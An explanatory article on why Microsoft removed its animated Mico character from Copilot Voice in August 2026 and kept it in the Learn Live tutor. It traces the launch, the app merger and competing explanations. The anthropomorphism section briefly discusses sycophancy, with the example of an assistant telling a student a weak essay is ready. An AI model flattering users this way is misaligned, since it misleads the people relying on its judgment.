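# Microsoft's removal of the Mico character from Copilot Voice and its move to Learn Live

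## What Mico was and how Microsoft introduced it

Mico is an animated character, a floating blob with a face, that Microsoft added to the voice mode of its AI assistant Copilot in October 2025. In August 2026 Microsoft began removing Mico from ordinary voice conversations and kept it only in Learn Live, a spoken tutoring mode. GeekWire, a Seattle technology news site, reported on August 13 that the removal was part of the merger of the consumer and business Copilot apps.

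Copilot is a general-purpose assistant. People ask it questions, have it draft or summarize text, and can connect it to their email and files. Until the merger, Microsoft offered Microsoft 365 Copilot for users of its office software and a separate consumer app, which included Mico.

Copilot Voice is a mode for talking with Copilot aloud. According to Microsoft, the user presses a microphone icon, hears a greeting and starts talking. Copilot replies aloud, and a written transcript is available after the conversation ends. Users can choose which voice they hear. Microsoft launched the mode with four voices in 2024, about a year before Mico, according to VentureBeat. Mico replaced what Neowin's *Microsoft gives Copilot visual appearance with real-time expressions and emotions* called "some abstract animation," which was all the screen had shown during a conversation.

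### What users saw

The Associated Press (2025) described Mico as a cartoon face, shaped like a blob or a flame, that changed color, spun around and wore glasses in study mode. Its expression changed with the conversation. Jacob Andreou, then Microsoft AI's vice president for product and growth, told the AP that Mico's face changed when a user talked about something sad. Warren's *Meet Mico, Microsoft’s AI version of Clippy*, in The Verge, quotes Andreou as saying the expressions reacted "almost immediately".

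Users could also change Mico's shape by tapping it and its color by using a theme button or just asking, according to TestingCatalog's *Microsoft Copilot update brings Clippy, Mico and group chat*. In *Mico*, a post on the product-listing site Product Hunt, Zuo gave "turn forest green" as a spoken command that worked. Repeated taps turned Mico into Clippy, the paper clip that offered advice in Microsoft Office in the late 1990s.

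Reports of Mico's default setting conflict. Warren wrote that Microsoft was turning Mico on by default in voice mode, with an option to turn it off. Windows Central's *Meet the new face of Copilot* (2025) said users would not see Mico unless they enabled it. Microsoft called Mico "optional", which fits either account. Warren's is more likely because it came with an interview with the executive in charge, and because the Associated Press and TestingCatalog both wrote about how to switch Mico off, which they would have had little reason to do if it were off by default.

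Mico's availability caused similar confusion. At launch it was available only in the United States, as a footnote to Microsoft's published announcement confirms, but a draft of the announcement also listed the United Kingdom and Canada. Engadget's *Mico is Microsoft's Clippy for the AI age* repeated the draft's list from The Verge, where Warren's article now carries a correction.

### The name and the earlier tests

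Microsoft said in that announcement that the name was a nod to "Microsoft Copilot". An Associated Press photo caption gives another origin, "Microsoft Integrated Companion", but nothing in Microsoft's post supports it.

Microsoft had been preparing the character for months. In April 2025 Mustafa Suleyman, the chief executive of Microsoft AI, said that users would soon be able to personalize Copilot's appearance, and a Microsoft video showed several possible designs. Microsoft began a public test in July under the name Copilot Appearance. Thurrott's *Copilot Appearance Gives Real-time Expressions to Microsoft’s AI Assistant* reported that selected users in the United States, the United Kingdom and Canada could try it, and that Microsoft did not offer it in the enterprise version of Copilot. According to The Decoder's *Microsoft revives Clippy as an AI blob in a new Copilot Appearance*, testers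 switched on "Appearance" in the voice settings, and a blob then responded to their speech with smiles, nods and other gestures. Suleyman said that month that Copilot would have "a kind of permanent identity" and a room to live in, and that it would age.

The design studio Psyop worked on the character with Microsoft. On its portfolio page, *Copilot*, Psyop describes exploring hundreds of directions, from fully expressive figures to nearly formless shapes, and concluding that the most legible design worked better than the most complex. Psyop mentions "iterative testing" but gives no results, so the page is evidence of what the designers wanted, not of how users responded.

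In one of these tests, a build that appears to predate the launch, the blob already had the name Mico and a second costume. TestingCatalog's *Microsoft tests Mico, a new tutor for Copilot Study Mode* describes it turning from blue to yellow, with a hat and glasses, beside a virtual board that did not yet update. The tutor role was therefore part of Microsoft's plan from early on, and the company did not invent it in 2026 to give Mico a new use.

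Microsoft also tried faces that looked much more human. Its *Introducing a more immersive chat experience with Copilot Portraits* describes 40 animated portraits of people, offered to a limited group of users and stylized so that nobody would take them for photographs. Microsoft restricted the portraits to adults, capped the time per session and per day, and clearly indicated that the user was talking to an AI. The launch announcement for Mico mentions no such limits, which suggests that Microsoft saw less risk in a blob than in a human face. In March 2026, five months before Mico's removal, TestingCatalog's *Microsoft tests Portraits in Voice Mode for Copilot, Sage, and Pax* reported two more human-like characters in test builds, as alternatives to Mico.

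### The Fall Release

Microsoft announced Mico on October 23, 2025, as one of 12 features in the Copilot Fall Release. Several of the others also made Copilot more personal or more sociable. Long-term memory let users ask Copilot to remember, for example, that they were training for a marathon, and Warren reported that Mico would use it to bring up facts about the user. Groups let up to 32 people join one conversation with Copilot. A conversation style called "real talk" made Copilot more willing to challenge users' assumptions; Microsoft limited it to signed-in adults. Learn Live turned Copilot into a spoken tutor that guides learners with questions. The rest included links to Gmail and Google Drive, better-sourced health answers and new functions in the Edge browser.

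Suleyman presented all this as technology that serves people. He described an AI companion with warmth, a personality and now an appearance, which would support users and sometimes push back. He wrote that Microsoft was building AI that "gets you back to your life", not chasing engagement or screen time.

Some coverage credited Mico with more than Microsoft had. Axios' *Microsoft bets on friendlier AI companion called Mico* reports Microsoft as saying that Mico "challenges assumptions with care" and "adapts to your vibe". In Microsoft's post, those phrases describe real talk, in a paragraph that comes after the one on Mico and begins with "Separately". Engadget similarly applied to Mico Suleyman's promise that Copilot would push back respectfully. The mistake is easy to make because users encounter the voice, tone and face together and naturally take them for one character, but they are different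 parts of the product that Microsoft can change separately.

### The layers of a voice assistant

It helps to think of Copilot Voice with Mico as four layers:

- The language model, a program trained on very large amounts of text (and in newer systems also sound), works out what to reply.
- The voice is the sound of that reply: its accent, pitch and pace.
- The conversational manner is how Copilot puts things, including how warm, chatty or blunt it is and how readily it disagrees.
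- The animation is what moves on the screen.

The first three are hard to separate. A Microsoft spokesperson told VentureBeat in 2024 that Copilot Voice ran on OpenAI models that Microsoft had fine-tuned, or trained further for its own purposes, and that Copilot Voice "responds differently" as a result. So part of the manner comes from the model itself. Microsoft identified the model behind the new voice mode as GPT-4o-Realtime-Preview, and Tom's Guide's *Microsoft Copilot Voice is more human-like than ChatGPT* described the system as going straight from voice to voice without first turning the user's speech into text. In such a design one model produces both the words and the sound, so the voice was not fully separate from the model either. Microsoft has since changed parts of the system, and in 2026 it began to roll out its own speech-recognition model, MAI-Transcribe-1, in Copilot's voice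 mode.

Microsoft runs a second Mico in GroupMe, its group-messaging app. This Mico shares the friendly style of the animated character in Copilot but is text-only. It joins in the chat unprompted and quiets down if someone tells it to "chill out". Microsoft's *What is Mico on GroupMe?* warns users not to confuse the two.

Microsoft can remove Mico's animated face without changing Copilot's model, voice or manner. Copilot Voice worked for about a year before Mico existed, and after Mico launched, any user could switch it off and keep talking. When Microsoft withdrew the character, it told users in *Frequently asked questions about retiring Copilot features* that the animated Mico would go and voice conversations would continue. Without Mico, Copilot may be just as warm in what it says and just as prone to flattery. Evidence that warm wording helps or harms users does not necessarily apply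 to a warm face.

People may talk differently to a face than to a blank screen, so removing Mico could change the conversation even though the software behind the replies stayed the same. Microsoft also said that some aspects of the voice experience "may evolve" as it updates the product, so a user who finds Copilot colder after the update cannot be sure that Mico's absence is the reason.

Much less is public about what drove the animation. Microsoft said that Mico reacted in real time and that its colors changed to reflect the user's interactions. Andreou's example of a sad topic suggests that the system responded to what the user was talking about, but it could equally have responded to a sad tone of voice or to the wording of Copilot's own reply. Microsoft did not say which in its launch post or support pages. Nor did it say whether the language model or a separate program selected each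 expression, or whether the movements came from a fixed set. The Decoder reported that the July prototype built on Microsoft's synthetic speech technology, but this only slightly limits the possible explanations. Psyop lists expression studies, motion passes and "behavioral prototypes" among its work but does not explain what triggered an expression in the finished product.

This gap limits how much one can infer from Mico's face. A worried look might have reflected a fairly good estimate of the user's mood or a reaction to the word "funeral", and an observer often couldn't have told which.

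### Anthropomorphism, attachment and sycophancy

*Anthropomorphism* is attributing human traits, such as feelings or intentions, to something that is not human. Andreou did this when telling the Associated Press that users could see Mico dance around "as it gets excited with you". Users could see a shape moving quickly, and excitement is a very natural interpretation of that movement.

*Human-like design* means the features of a product that invite this interpretation, such as a face, a voice, a name or a warm manner, whereas anthropomorphism is the interpretation itself, made by the user. A design can be human-like without looking much like a human being. Mico had no body, but it had a name, and it smiled and nodded. Microsoft's leaders were wary of making AI too human-like. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, had said in 2024, "I don't like anthropomorphizing AI", as The Decoder recalled,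 and Suleyman wrote in August 2025 that AI should be built "for people; not to be a digital person". Andreou described Mico as a middle course between companies that avoid giving AI any embodiment and those that sell AI girlfriends, though it is debatable whether a cute blob with a permanent identity sits in the middle.

*Sycophancy* is an assistant's tendency to tell users what they want to hear rather than what is accurate. For example, if a student reads a weak essay aloud to Copilot and asks whether it is ready to hand in, a sycophantic reply is yes. That reply would be a problem even with Mico switched off, but a smile and a nod could make it worse by adding nonverbal approval. Andreou told the Associated Press that sycophancy may please users in the short term without moving them closer to their goals, and Microsoft said it had designed Copilot to be supportive without being sycophantic.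 The triggers for Mico's expressions are not public, so outsiders cannot tell whether its nods met the same standard.

*Attachment* is a user's one-sided emotional bond with an assistant or character, and Microsoft wanted users to form at least a weak one with Mico. Andreou told Warren that the technology would fade into the background and users would "build this connection" with a cute orb. By August 2026, Microsoft was addressing users who had formed that connection. It told them that saved colors and looks would not carry over after the update, and that anyone fond of a particular look should take a screenshot first.

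## What changed in August 2026 and the reasons Microsoft gave

Microsoft explained Mico's removal in a few short answers on its support page about retired features, which also advised users to take a screenshot of a favorite look. The page covers Group Chat, Copilot Labs and Mico. Mico is the only one that Microsoft told users they could keep using, "just in a different place".

Apart from Mico's removal, little changed for people who used Copilot Voice. Past voice conversations stayed in the chat history and moved with the account. Users did not have to do anything, though Microsoft warned that usage limits might apply to voice conversations.

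Microsoft wrote both that Mico "is moving to Learn Live" and that it "continues" there. The second wording is more accurate because Mico already appeared in study mode at launch. It seems to have lost one of its two roles in August without gaining a new one.

### The date

News of Mico's removal came out on Thursday, August 13, when Microsoft published the details of the app merger. Some coverage gave August 18 as Mico's last day. The Next Web's *Microsoft is killing its AI mascot, ten months after building it* reported that Copilot would lose five things on that date, including Mico.

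Microsoft began updating accounts on August 18 but gave no specific date for Mico's removal. It wrote that the removal would start in August and "roll out in waves", and that "there isn't a single date" because accounts update in batches. TechRepublic's *Microsoft Merges Copilot Apps as Features Disappear Starting Aug. 18* (2026) reported this correctly a day after the news broke.

The mistake arose because reporters put all the features into one list, although Microsoft had given the August 18 date for only some of them. On August 13 the support page had no exact date for any of its three features. By August 28 Microsoft had added August 18 to its answer about Group Chat but had not changed its answers about Mico. Its separate pages on Podcasts and Deep Research did give August 18. Some people may have kept Mico well past that day, since the worldwide rollout of the new app for Windows and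 Mac did not start until mid-September.

### What Microsoft said it had learned

Microsoft explained taking Mico out of Copilot Voice by saying that the character had "helped us learn about warmth, expressiveness," and how people want to talk to AI, and that these lessons "are shaping Copilot going forward".

Microsoft claims it learned from Mico and is now using what it learned, but it didn't name any lessons. Both claims are plausible, because a company that gives its users an animated character for ten months will learn something about how they respond. Users may have liked a warm voice and ignored the face, enjoyed the face but used Copilot no more often because of it, or found the face distracting. Any of these would fit what Microsoft wrote, and a designer deciding whether to give an assistant a face would want to know which it was.

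Learning from Mico also doesn't explain why Microsoft removed it. Microsoft could have written the same sentence if it had found that users loved the character and had kept it. Microsoft didn't say that the lessons counted against having a face in voice conversations, or that the face had no further use once the company had learned from it. It would have needed to say one of these to explain the removal.

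Microsoft cited no results comparing people who talked to Copilot with Mico on screen and people who talked to it without Mico. Users could switch Mico off, so the company could have compared the two groups. That comparison would have been weak, since people who left Mico on probably differed from people who turned it off. Showing Mico to a random half of users would have been a better test.

Microsoft had also described Mico differently at launch. *Human-centered AI* (2025), Microsoft's post announcing the Fall Release, presented warmth as something for users to enjoy, saying that Copilot "shows up with warmth, personality and even an appearance". Ten months later, Microsoft presented warmth as something Mico had helped it study. Both descriptions can be true, but the later one makes Mico sound more provisional than it did when Microsoft called the release a "milestone".

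### The case for tutoring

Microsoft's other reason was that Learn is "where the character has the most room to grow", because tutoring sessions give Mico "more to react to and teach through".

This is plausible as a point about design. If someone asks Copilot Voice how long to boil an egg, the answer takes a few seconds, and an animated face can do little in that time except smile. A student working through fractions gets some steps right, makes mistakes and hesitates before reaching the answer, which gives the character reasons to nod or look puzzled along the way. "Teach through" probably refers to Learn Live's whiteboard and visual cues, which a character can point at.

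But some voice conversations go beyond quick questions like how to boil an egg. Andreou's example at launch was a sad topic, and a long talk about a bad week surely gives a character as much to react to as a lesson on fractions. Microsoft's comparison therefore works best if most people used Copilot Voice for quick questions. Microsoft presumably knows whether they did, but it did not say.

The claim also covers only what Mico can do in a lesson. Microsoft did not say that students learn more with Mico on screen than with the voice and whiteboard alone, a question researchers have tested with other animated tutors. It offered no trial results or teachers' reports.

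The reason for keeping Mico in Learn Live also doesn't explain its removal from Copilot Voice, since the character could have appeared in both. The explanation would need some drawback to keeping Mico in voice conversations, such as the engineering work or a cartoon looking out of place in an app for office workers. Read charitably, the two reasons together mean that Microsoft had learned what it could from Mico in open-ended conversation, and that further work on the character would achieve more in tutoring. That would be a sensible basis for the decision, but Microsoft didn't spell it out.

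### What Microsoft left out

Microsoft published no usage figures for Mico, so outsiders don't know how many people saw the character, how many switched it off or whether it made conversations longer.

Copilot's overall numbers do not show how many people saw Mico either. Microsoft does not disclose how many people use the consumer app, according to GeekWire's *Microsoft starts merging its Copilot consumer and business apps* (2026), which cited an estimate of 38.5 million monthly users in July from the analytics firm Sensor Tower. Only people who used voice mode could have seen Mico, so its audience was smaller by an unknown amount.

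Microsoft is more forthcoming about its business product. In July it said Microsoft 365 Copilot had passed 30 million paid seats, up from 20 million in April. When a company publishes one number and withholds the other, the withheld number is probably less impressive, though this is weak evidence about Mico in particular. GeekWire noted that Andreou, who took charge of Copilot in March, wrote in a July memo about moving on from features that weren't gaining traction, but Microsoft told users nothing like that about Mico.

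Microsoft was just as vague about whether Mico would return to Copilot Voice. On its support page, it wrote only that it had no "additional details to share at this time". By contrast, when Microsoft warned that Copilot Health, another consumer feature, might be missing for some users during the update, it promised that the feature would come back. It made no such promise about Mico, so a return any time soon looks possible but unlikely.

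### The app merger

Microsoft removed Mico during the Copilot app merger, which it had been working toward for months. In March, the company said in *Announcing Copilot leadership update* (2026) that it would bring consumer and commercial Copilot together "as one unified effort". According to Redmond Channel Partner's *Microsoft Unifies Copilot Apps* (2026), Microsoft had previously offered separate Copilot tools in Windows, Microsoft 365, GitHub and elsewhere, and customers were unsure which app to use.

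The merger joined two of these, the consumer Copilot app and the Microsoft 365 Copilot app, into a single app named Microsoft Copilot. Microsoft introduced it in stages, which it set out in a notice to administrators and in other announcements:

- In the week of August 13, a small group of Windows Insiders, who volunteer to test early versions of Microsoft's software, moved to the new app.
- In mid-August, the worldwide rollout began on phones and the web. Windows and Mac users could opt in early.
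- On August 18, Microsoft began updating accounts.
- In early September, it was due to start redirecting the business version's old web address to a new one. It had planned this for late August, but Microsoft (2026) postponed it to give customers more time.
- In mid-September, the worldwide rollout began on Windows and Mac.

Microsoft said that chats, images and most other content would carry over to the merged app, and that files would go to OneDrive, its cloud storage service. People who used the consumer app on a phone had to download a new version. Users could sign in with a work account, a personal account or both, and Microsoft said that no data would pass between the two accounts. Basic chat remained free, but some users would reach the limits sooner than before.

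Windows Central's *Microsoft begins unified Copilot app rollout* reported that people coming from the consumer app would see an interface closer to that of Microsoft 365 Copilot, while people coming from Microsoft 365 Copilot would notice little more than a new name and a slightly different icon. Herrera (2026), in *Microsoft begins to merge consumer and enterprise Copilot apps*, likewise wrote that the changes would mostly affect consumer users. In effect, the business app was replacing the consumer app, which Mico was part of.

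This helps explain why Microsoft removed Mico in August, but it does not establish that the company had to. Voice conversations continued after the merger, and Microsoft cited no technical obstacle to keeping the animation that went with them.

Microsoft followed the merged app with a larger redesign, the Copilot "super app", which it unveiled on September 25. The redesign adds a coding tool and Autopilot, a feature for AI agents that carry out tasks on their own. Annie Pearl, a Microsoft vice president, described the goal as "an all-in-one productivity suite" (Herrera, 2026, *Microsoft unveils Copilot super app, targeting business users with AI agents*). Most of the new features were still in early testing. Autopilot users can give their agent a name and a role, so Microsoft had not abandoned human-like design, even in an office product.

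### The other retired features

Microsoft retired four other Copilot features at about the same time. Group Chat, which had launched alongside Mico under the name Groups, let several people share a conversation. Podcasts turned websites and documents into AI-generated audio discussions. Deep Research searched the web and wrote long reports, and Copilot Labs let users try early experiments. Microsoft had announced that it was ending Podcasts and Deep Research before the news about Mico, and Thurrott's *Microsoft is Retiring Copilot Deep Research and Podcasts* reported it in July.

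The table sets Microsoft's explanation for each removal beside what users could keep.

| Feature | What users kept or could use instead | Microsoft's stated reason |
|---|---|---|
| Mico in Copilot Voice | Voice conversations, and Mico in Learn Live | It had taught Microsoft about warmth and expressiveness, and had more room to grow in tutoring |
| Group Chat | Microsoft's pages conflict | A focus on "streamlined, high-quality interactions", with lessons going into the rest of Copilot |
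| Podcasts | Only the files they downloaded in time | None |
| Deep Research for consumers | Old reports, and a similar tool, Researcher, on the Premium plan | None |
| Copilot Labs | Other early-access programs, including Frontier and MAI Playground | Bringing experiments together to make them easier to find and to improve feedback |

Microsoft gave conflicting accounts of what would happen to old Group Chat conversations. On the page that also covers Mico, it said that group threads and messages would not carry over. In its general guide to the update, it said that each group chat would become a one-to-one conversation with Copilot, in which users would keep their own messages but lose other people's contributions. Users who saved their conversations beforehand would still have a copy in either case.

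Microsoft was least forthcoming about Podcasts. Its support page includes a question about why the feature is no longer available, but the answer only repeats that it is ending and thanks customers for their feedback. Microsoft's *Deep Research is being retired in the Copilot app* also gives no reason, but the choice of replacement may point to one. The replacement, Researcher, requires Microsoft 365 Premium, which costs $19.99 a month according to Notebookcheck. Office Watch's *Two Copilot Apps Become One* argues that Microsoft designed many of the changes accompanying the merger to cut its costs and get more money from customers. That is a plausible explanation for retiring Deep Research, because a long report takes much more computing than a short answer and Microsoft now reserves new reports for Premium subscribers. It explains Mico's removal less well, since Microsoft did not offer to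 keep the character in Copilot Voice for anyone who paid.

Microsoft said of both Group Chat and Mico that it had learned from the feature and would use the lessons elsewhere in Copilot. Since it ended Group Chat completely, this shared reason does little to explain why it treated Mico differently. Microsoft made the tutoring argument only for Mico. That argument is specific enough to explain why the character stayed in Learn Live while Group Chat and Podcasts disappeared, but it does much less to explain why people chatting with Copilot in September could no longer see Mico.

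## How the press reacted, and the rival explanations

News outlets took the facts of Mico's move from the same Microsoft support page, so they differed mainly in how they described it. GeekWire, which reported the story first, grouped Mico with Microsoft's other discarded characters but called the move "a semi-retirement, for now" because Mico would remain in Learn Live. Engadget's *Mico, Microsoft's weird lil' AI guy, has been demoted* likened Microsoft's explanation to the one people give when the family dog goes to a farm. The Verge chose a more neutral headline, *Microsoft’s Clippy-like Mico character is no longer the face of Copilot*, but also added Mico to the "long list" of helpers that Microsoft has retired. The Next Web wrote in its headline that Microsoft was "killing" its mascot, but the article described a move to the education section.

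Outlets in other languages were also critical. Begeek's *Mico perd sa place dans Copilot Voice et rejoint Learn Live* (2026) calls the move "une vraie rétrogradation" (a real demotion) rather than an outright removal. In Hungary, PCWPlus' *Tíz hónap után száműzi a Microsoft a Copilot kabaláját* describes Microsoft as banishing its mascot after ten months. Erard (2026) writes in the Spanish-language *Microsoft tira la toalla con Mico, el asistente de voz de Copilot* that Microsoft is throwing in the towel and that Mico will end up in a forgettable corner, as Clippy did.

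"Demotion" is probably the most accurate of these words, because Mico lost the more prominent of its two roles and kept the other. But it also suggests that Mico had performed badly, and none of these outlets had figures showing that.

The outlets' agreement adds little evidence that Mico failed. The Verge credited GeekWire with the earlier report, Engadget thanked The Verge, and The Next Web cited both GeekWire and Engadget. The several outlets that imply this are mostly repeating one interpretation of one support page.

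Some coverage also overstated the loss. Erard credited Mico with remembering past conversations and connecting to Outlook and Gmail, but these were functions of Copilot.

Users' reactions are almost undocumented. GeekWire, Engadget, The Next Web, Begeek and Erard quote no users. Engadget's remark about "the rare person who actually wants to use Copilot" is the writer's joke, and Erard only suggested that Mico might have been a distraction or an annoyance in voice mode.

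### Microsoft's own account

Microsoft said it had learned about warmth and expressiveness from Mico and the character had more room to grow in tutoring. Begeek largely accepted this, describing Mico as a full-scale test of intonation, presence and tone. The early build in which Mico already wore a tutor's hat and glasses supports Microsoft's claim about tutoring.

The idea that Mico was a test fits the launch less well. Microsoft had already run a public test in July 2025. In October it presented Mico as a regular feature, in a post that described what "a relationship with an AI companion" should feel like. Companies don't usually withdraw a regular feature because they have finished learning from it.

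If Microsoft's account is complete, Mico should keep improving in Learn Live, perhaps with new gestures or better use of the whiteboard, and Copilot's voice should become warmer or more expressive. Microsoft's later announcements provide little evidence either way. Its summary of the Copilot news from its Ignite conference in November 2026 named Home, Autopilot, Workspaces and Code, none of which is a tutoring feature. This is only slight evidence against the company's account, because Ignite is for business and technical customers, and Microsoft would have little reason to show them a cartoon tutor.

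### From companion to work tool

GeekWire, The Next Web and PCWPlus all favored a change of strategy as the explanation. On this view, Microsoft now wanted Copilot to be a tool for work instead of a companion, so it had little use for an animated character.

The best evidence comes from two internal messages. In one, a March 2026 memo that Microsoft published, Nadella told employees that AI was moving from answering questions to carrying out multi-step tasks. He combined the consumer and business Copilot teams and put Andreou in charge of how the combined product looked and worked. Suleyman's job narrowed to building AI models.

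Andreou wrote the second message, a July memo that the news site The Information obtained. According to The Decoder's *Microsoft follows Anthropic and OpenAI into the AI super app race*, he wrote that Copilot should focus on "real work", be "optimized for outcomes" and "earn the right to exist". The Next Web wrote that a color-changing blob would obviously not meet that standard.

Neither Nadella's memo nor The Decoder's summary of Andreou's memo mentions Mico. The summary does name Podcasts and Copilot Labs among the things the team had "stripped out" because they weren't working. Andreou may not yet have decided to remove Mico, or The Decoder may have left Mico out of its summary. As summarized, the memo shows what Andreou valued in general but not what he thought of Mico.

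Andreou had already been making cuts for months. In May he posted about removing Copilot from places where it didn't belong, then deleted the post. In *Microsoft is slowly phasing out Copilot from some parts of Windows 11* (2026), Windows Latest took the deletion to mean that the cleanup was real and that Microsoft found it embarrassing. After so many other cuts, Mico's removal looks less like a rejection of animated characters.

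Anyone who held the strategy view in August would have expected Microsoft's next big release to be about work, and it was. The new Copilot of September 25 has three sections, which Constantin (2026), in *‘A new OS for work’*, describes:

- Home combines chat with Cowork, an agent that takes a task and carries it through to the end.
- Code lets people build apps and dashboards by describing them in plain language.
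- Autopilot is an agent that keeps working while its user is away, and colleagues can mention it in Teams or Outlook as they would a person.

Nadella called the result "a new OS for work". Rubino (2026), in *The AI built for work*, called it a strategic reset, and Herrera wrote that Microsoft had "returned to basics" by aiming its most capable technology at business customers. The French article *Microsoft se retire de la course aux chatbots personnels* went further, saying Microsoft had given up on Copilot as a consumer companion and left that market to competitors such as OpenAI.

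That last claim is too strong, because Microsoft still offers a free version, and Herrera reported that individual subscribers on some paid plans would be able to test the coding tool later in the year. Much of the new Copilot was also unfinished when Microsoft announced it. Millward (2026) reported in *Home, Code, Autopilot Mark Major Microsoft Copilot Overhaul* that Home would reach an early-access program "in the coming weeks" and that Autopilot would start in a private preview.

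The strategy explanation doesn't fit two of Microsoft's decisions well. Deep Research was about as close to real work as anything in the consumer app, yet Microsoft withdrew it from consumers at about the same time as Mico, probably to save money. The strategy also doesn't explain why Microsoft kept Mico in Learn Live, though the company may count studying as a kind of work.

Autopilot is also an awkward case. Constantin reports that each agent has its own identity and memory, and Suleyman had wanted Copilot to have a permanent identity.

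If the strategy explanation is right, Microsoft probably won't put another animated character into ordinary Copilot conversations soon. Mico's return, or a public launch of Sage or Pax, the characters Microsoft was testing in March, would be strong evidence against that explanation.

### Did Andreou end Suleyman's idea?

In The Next Web's account of the change of strategy, Suleyman built Copilot around personality, Andreou took over and cut the personality, and the change of leadership and the cuts "are the same decision". GeekWire's account is similar but more cautious.

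This explanation is too simple because Andreou took part in the launch. He presented Mico in an interview with The Verge in October 2025, and GeekWire reported in March 2026 that he had already been leading the consumer Copilot effort before his promotion. If Mico was a mistake, he was partly responsible for it. He was promoting his employer's product in the interview, though, so his enthusiasm is weak evidence of what he privately thought.

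Suleyman doesn't seem to have simply lost out either. In his March message, he wrote that he had been working with other leaders on a strategy to unify the consumer and business versions of Copilot. By his own account, then, he helped plan the merger during which Mico disappeared from voice mode. He also praised Andreou and said he would keep supporting him on product strategy, but the praise is weak evidence because executives usually write gracious things on these occasions and Microsoft edited the message slightly before publishing it.

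A likelier explanation is that Andreou's job changed. In October 2025 he was trying to make a consumer app grow, and a character people liked would have helped. From March he was responsible for a product that also had to appeal to companies and their IT departments. He could sensibly have wanted Mico in the first job and not in the second. He probably didn't act out of a dislike of consumer products, since he spent eight years at Snap, and GeekWire described him as "a consumer guy in a heavily enterprise-centric company".

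Someone other than Andreou may decide what happens to Mico next. On October 15, Parekh (2026) wrote in *AI*, discussing reporting by The Information, that another executive, Charles Lamanna, was now running Office and Copilot.

### Did warmth fail to win users?

GeekWire described Mico as part of a bet that warmth and personality would win users away from ChatGPT, and concluded, "It didn't turn out that way." The Next Web thought the bet had been reasonable, because if every assistant answers about equally well, people may choose the one most pleasant to use. But it suggested that few people had switched.

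Copilot is far behind its main rivals. The table includes the GeekWire and Next Web figures above and one from The Next Web's *The 33-year-old ex-Snap exec Nadella is trusting to fix Copilot*, which summarizes a Fortune profile.

| Reported in 2026 | Product | Figure | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Copilot | A low-single-digit share of global chatbot use | Statcounter estimate, cited by GeekWire |
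| March | Microsoft 365 Copilot | 15 million paying users, about 3% of the platform's users | GeekWire |
| June | Microsoft 365 Copilot | About 4.5% of 450 million Microsoft 365 customers pay for it | Fortune, summarized by The Next Web |
| July | Microsoft 365 Copilot | 30 million paid seats | Microsoft |
| July | Consumer Copilot app | About 38.5 million monthly users | Sensor Tower estimate |
| August | ChatGPT | Roughly 1 billion monthly users | The Next Web |
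| August | Gemini | 1 billion monthly users | The Next Web |

These numbers measure different things. A paid seat is a license, often bought by an employer, that its holder may rarely use, while a monthly user may have opened a free app once. We therefore can't rank the two Copilot products by comparing 30 million with 38.5 million. Such details hardly matter when comparing the consumer app with ChatGPT, because the gap is so large, about 26 to 1.

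But ChatGPT was far ahead before Mico existed, so the gap in July 2026 is little evidence of what the character changed. Measuring Mico's effect would require at least a figure for the consumer app from just before the launch, counted in the same way. Even then, the effect would be hard to isolate, because Microsoft introduced 11 other features on the same day and its rivals kept improving their own products in the meantime.

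Mico also reached too few of Copilot's users for its effect to show up in the total. Suppose, for illustration, that one in ten of the 38.5 million users talked to Copilot with Mico on screen, and that Mico kept 5% of them from leaving. That would be a good result for an animated character, but it would amount to about 190,000 people, or half a percent of the total. Outside estimates of an app's audience are probably not precise enough to detect a difference that small.

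Microsoft 365 Copilot, the business product, grew from 15 million paying users to 30 million paid seats without Mico. Nobody credits that growth to the character's absence, and blaming Mico for the consumer app's small audience makes no more sense.

Warmth may also have failed for reasons unrelated to Mico. Brent Thill, an analyst at the investment bank Jefferies, told Fortune that the general perception of Copilot was that "it stinks". People who think an assistant is bad at its job probably won't keep using it because it smiles. What Copilot said could also have been too warm or not warm enough, and the animation would not have caused either problem.

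A more modest version of this explanation is easier to believe. Perhaps Mico made no difference that Microsoft could detect, and the company saw no reason to keep maintaining it. The Next Web seems to have meant something like this when it called Mico the first of Microsoft's characters to be retired "for being unremarkable rather than embarrassing". Microsoft's silence about usage fits that description but doesn't confirm it.

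Microsoft says it is using what it learned about warmth to shape Copilot. If it had concluded that warmth itself was the problem, it should have done roughly the opposite and made Copilot's voice and manner cooler too.

The Next Web proposed watching whether the 38.5 million figure rises after the app merger. If it does not, the site wrote, Microsoft "removed the personality and gained nothing." This would be a fair test of the merger but a poor one of Mico's removal, because the new app also includes Word, Excel and PowerPoint, which could attract people themselves. Work and personal users also now share one app, so later estimates may not count the same group. The July figures appear to be the latest published.

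### A cartoon in an office app

Another possible explanation is the app merger, since Mico may have been a poor fit for an app shared between work and home. GeekWire and Notebookcheck both mentioned the removal and the merger together. It is easy to infer that a cartoon would be out of place in an office product, but neither outlet wrote that.

The obvious concern is Mico's appearance. A bouncing yellow blob might embarrass someone who opens Copilot in a meeting, and an IT department might not want to explain it. The business version of Copilot, which the merged app resembles, had never included Mico.

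Concern about appearances explains why Microsoft would hide Mico from office workers, but not why it also removed the character for people chatting at home. Microsoft could have shown Mico only to people signed in with a personal account, or left it off by default.

Engineering is a more plausible explanation. Before the merger, GeekWire had pointed out that the consumer and business versions used different data sources and architectures. Moving Mico's animation into the new app may have taken more work than Microsoft thought an optional decoration was worth. Each user lost Mico when Microsoft updated their account, which is consistent with the new voice mode having been built without it.

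However, Mico still moves and talks in Learn Live, so Microsoft evidently found the animation worth supporting there.

If engineering was the obstacle, Mico could return to voice conversations once the merger is finished and developers have time. If Microsoft thought the character looked wrong beside Word and Excel, the company will probably keep it out of them, and people with work accounts may never see it, even in Learn Live. Microsoft has refused to say whether Mico will return, which is consistent with both possibilities.

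### How much each explanation accounts for

Regulation should not be counted among the causes. The Next Web mentions the UK competition authority's investigation of Microsoft 365 Copilot, but in connection with bundling, and does not link it to Mico. Concern about how human-like chatbots might affect people was already in the news when Mico launched, and Fast Company Middle East's *Microsoft debuts Mico, Copilot’s AI alternative to Clippy* said developers faced a choice about how to present chatbots without causing harm. Microsoft did not cite that concern as a reason in August 2026, nor did GeekWire, Engadget or The Next Web suggest it.

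The change of strategy and the app merger were probably the main causes, and they are hard to separate because the merger was part of the strategy. Once Microsoft had decided that Copilot should help people get work done, a decorative character needed a justification. The merger then forced a decision in August, because Microsoft had to either move each feature of the consumer app to the new one or drop it.

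Disappointing results may have made the decision easier, but without usage figures that is a guess. Microsoft's account is most useful for explaining why it kept Mico as a tutor, since the company can more plausibly say that a tutor helps with "real work" than that a companion does.

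## Microsoft's earlier characters: Bob, Clippy and Cortana

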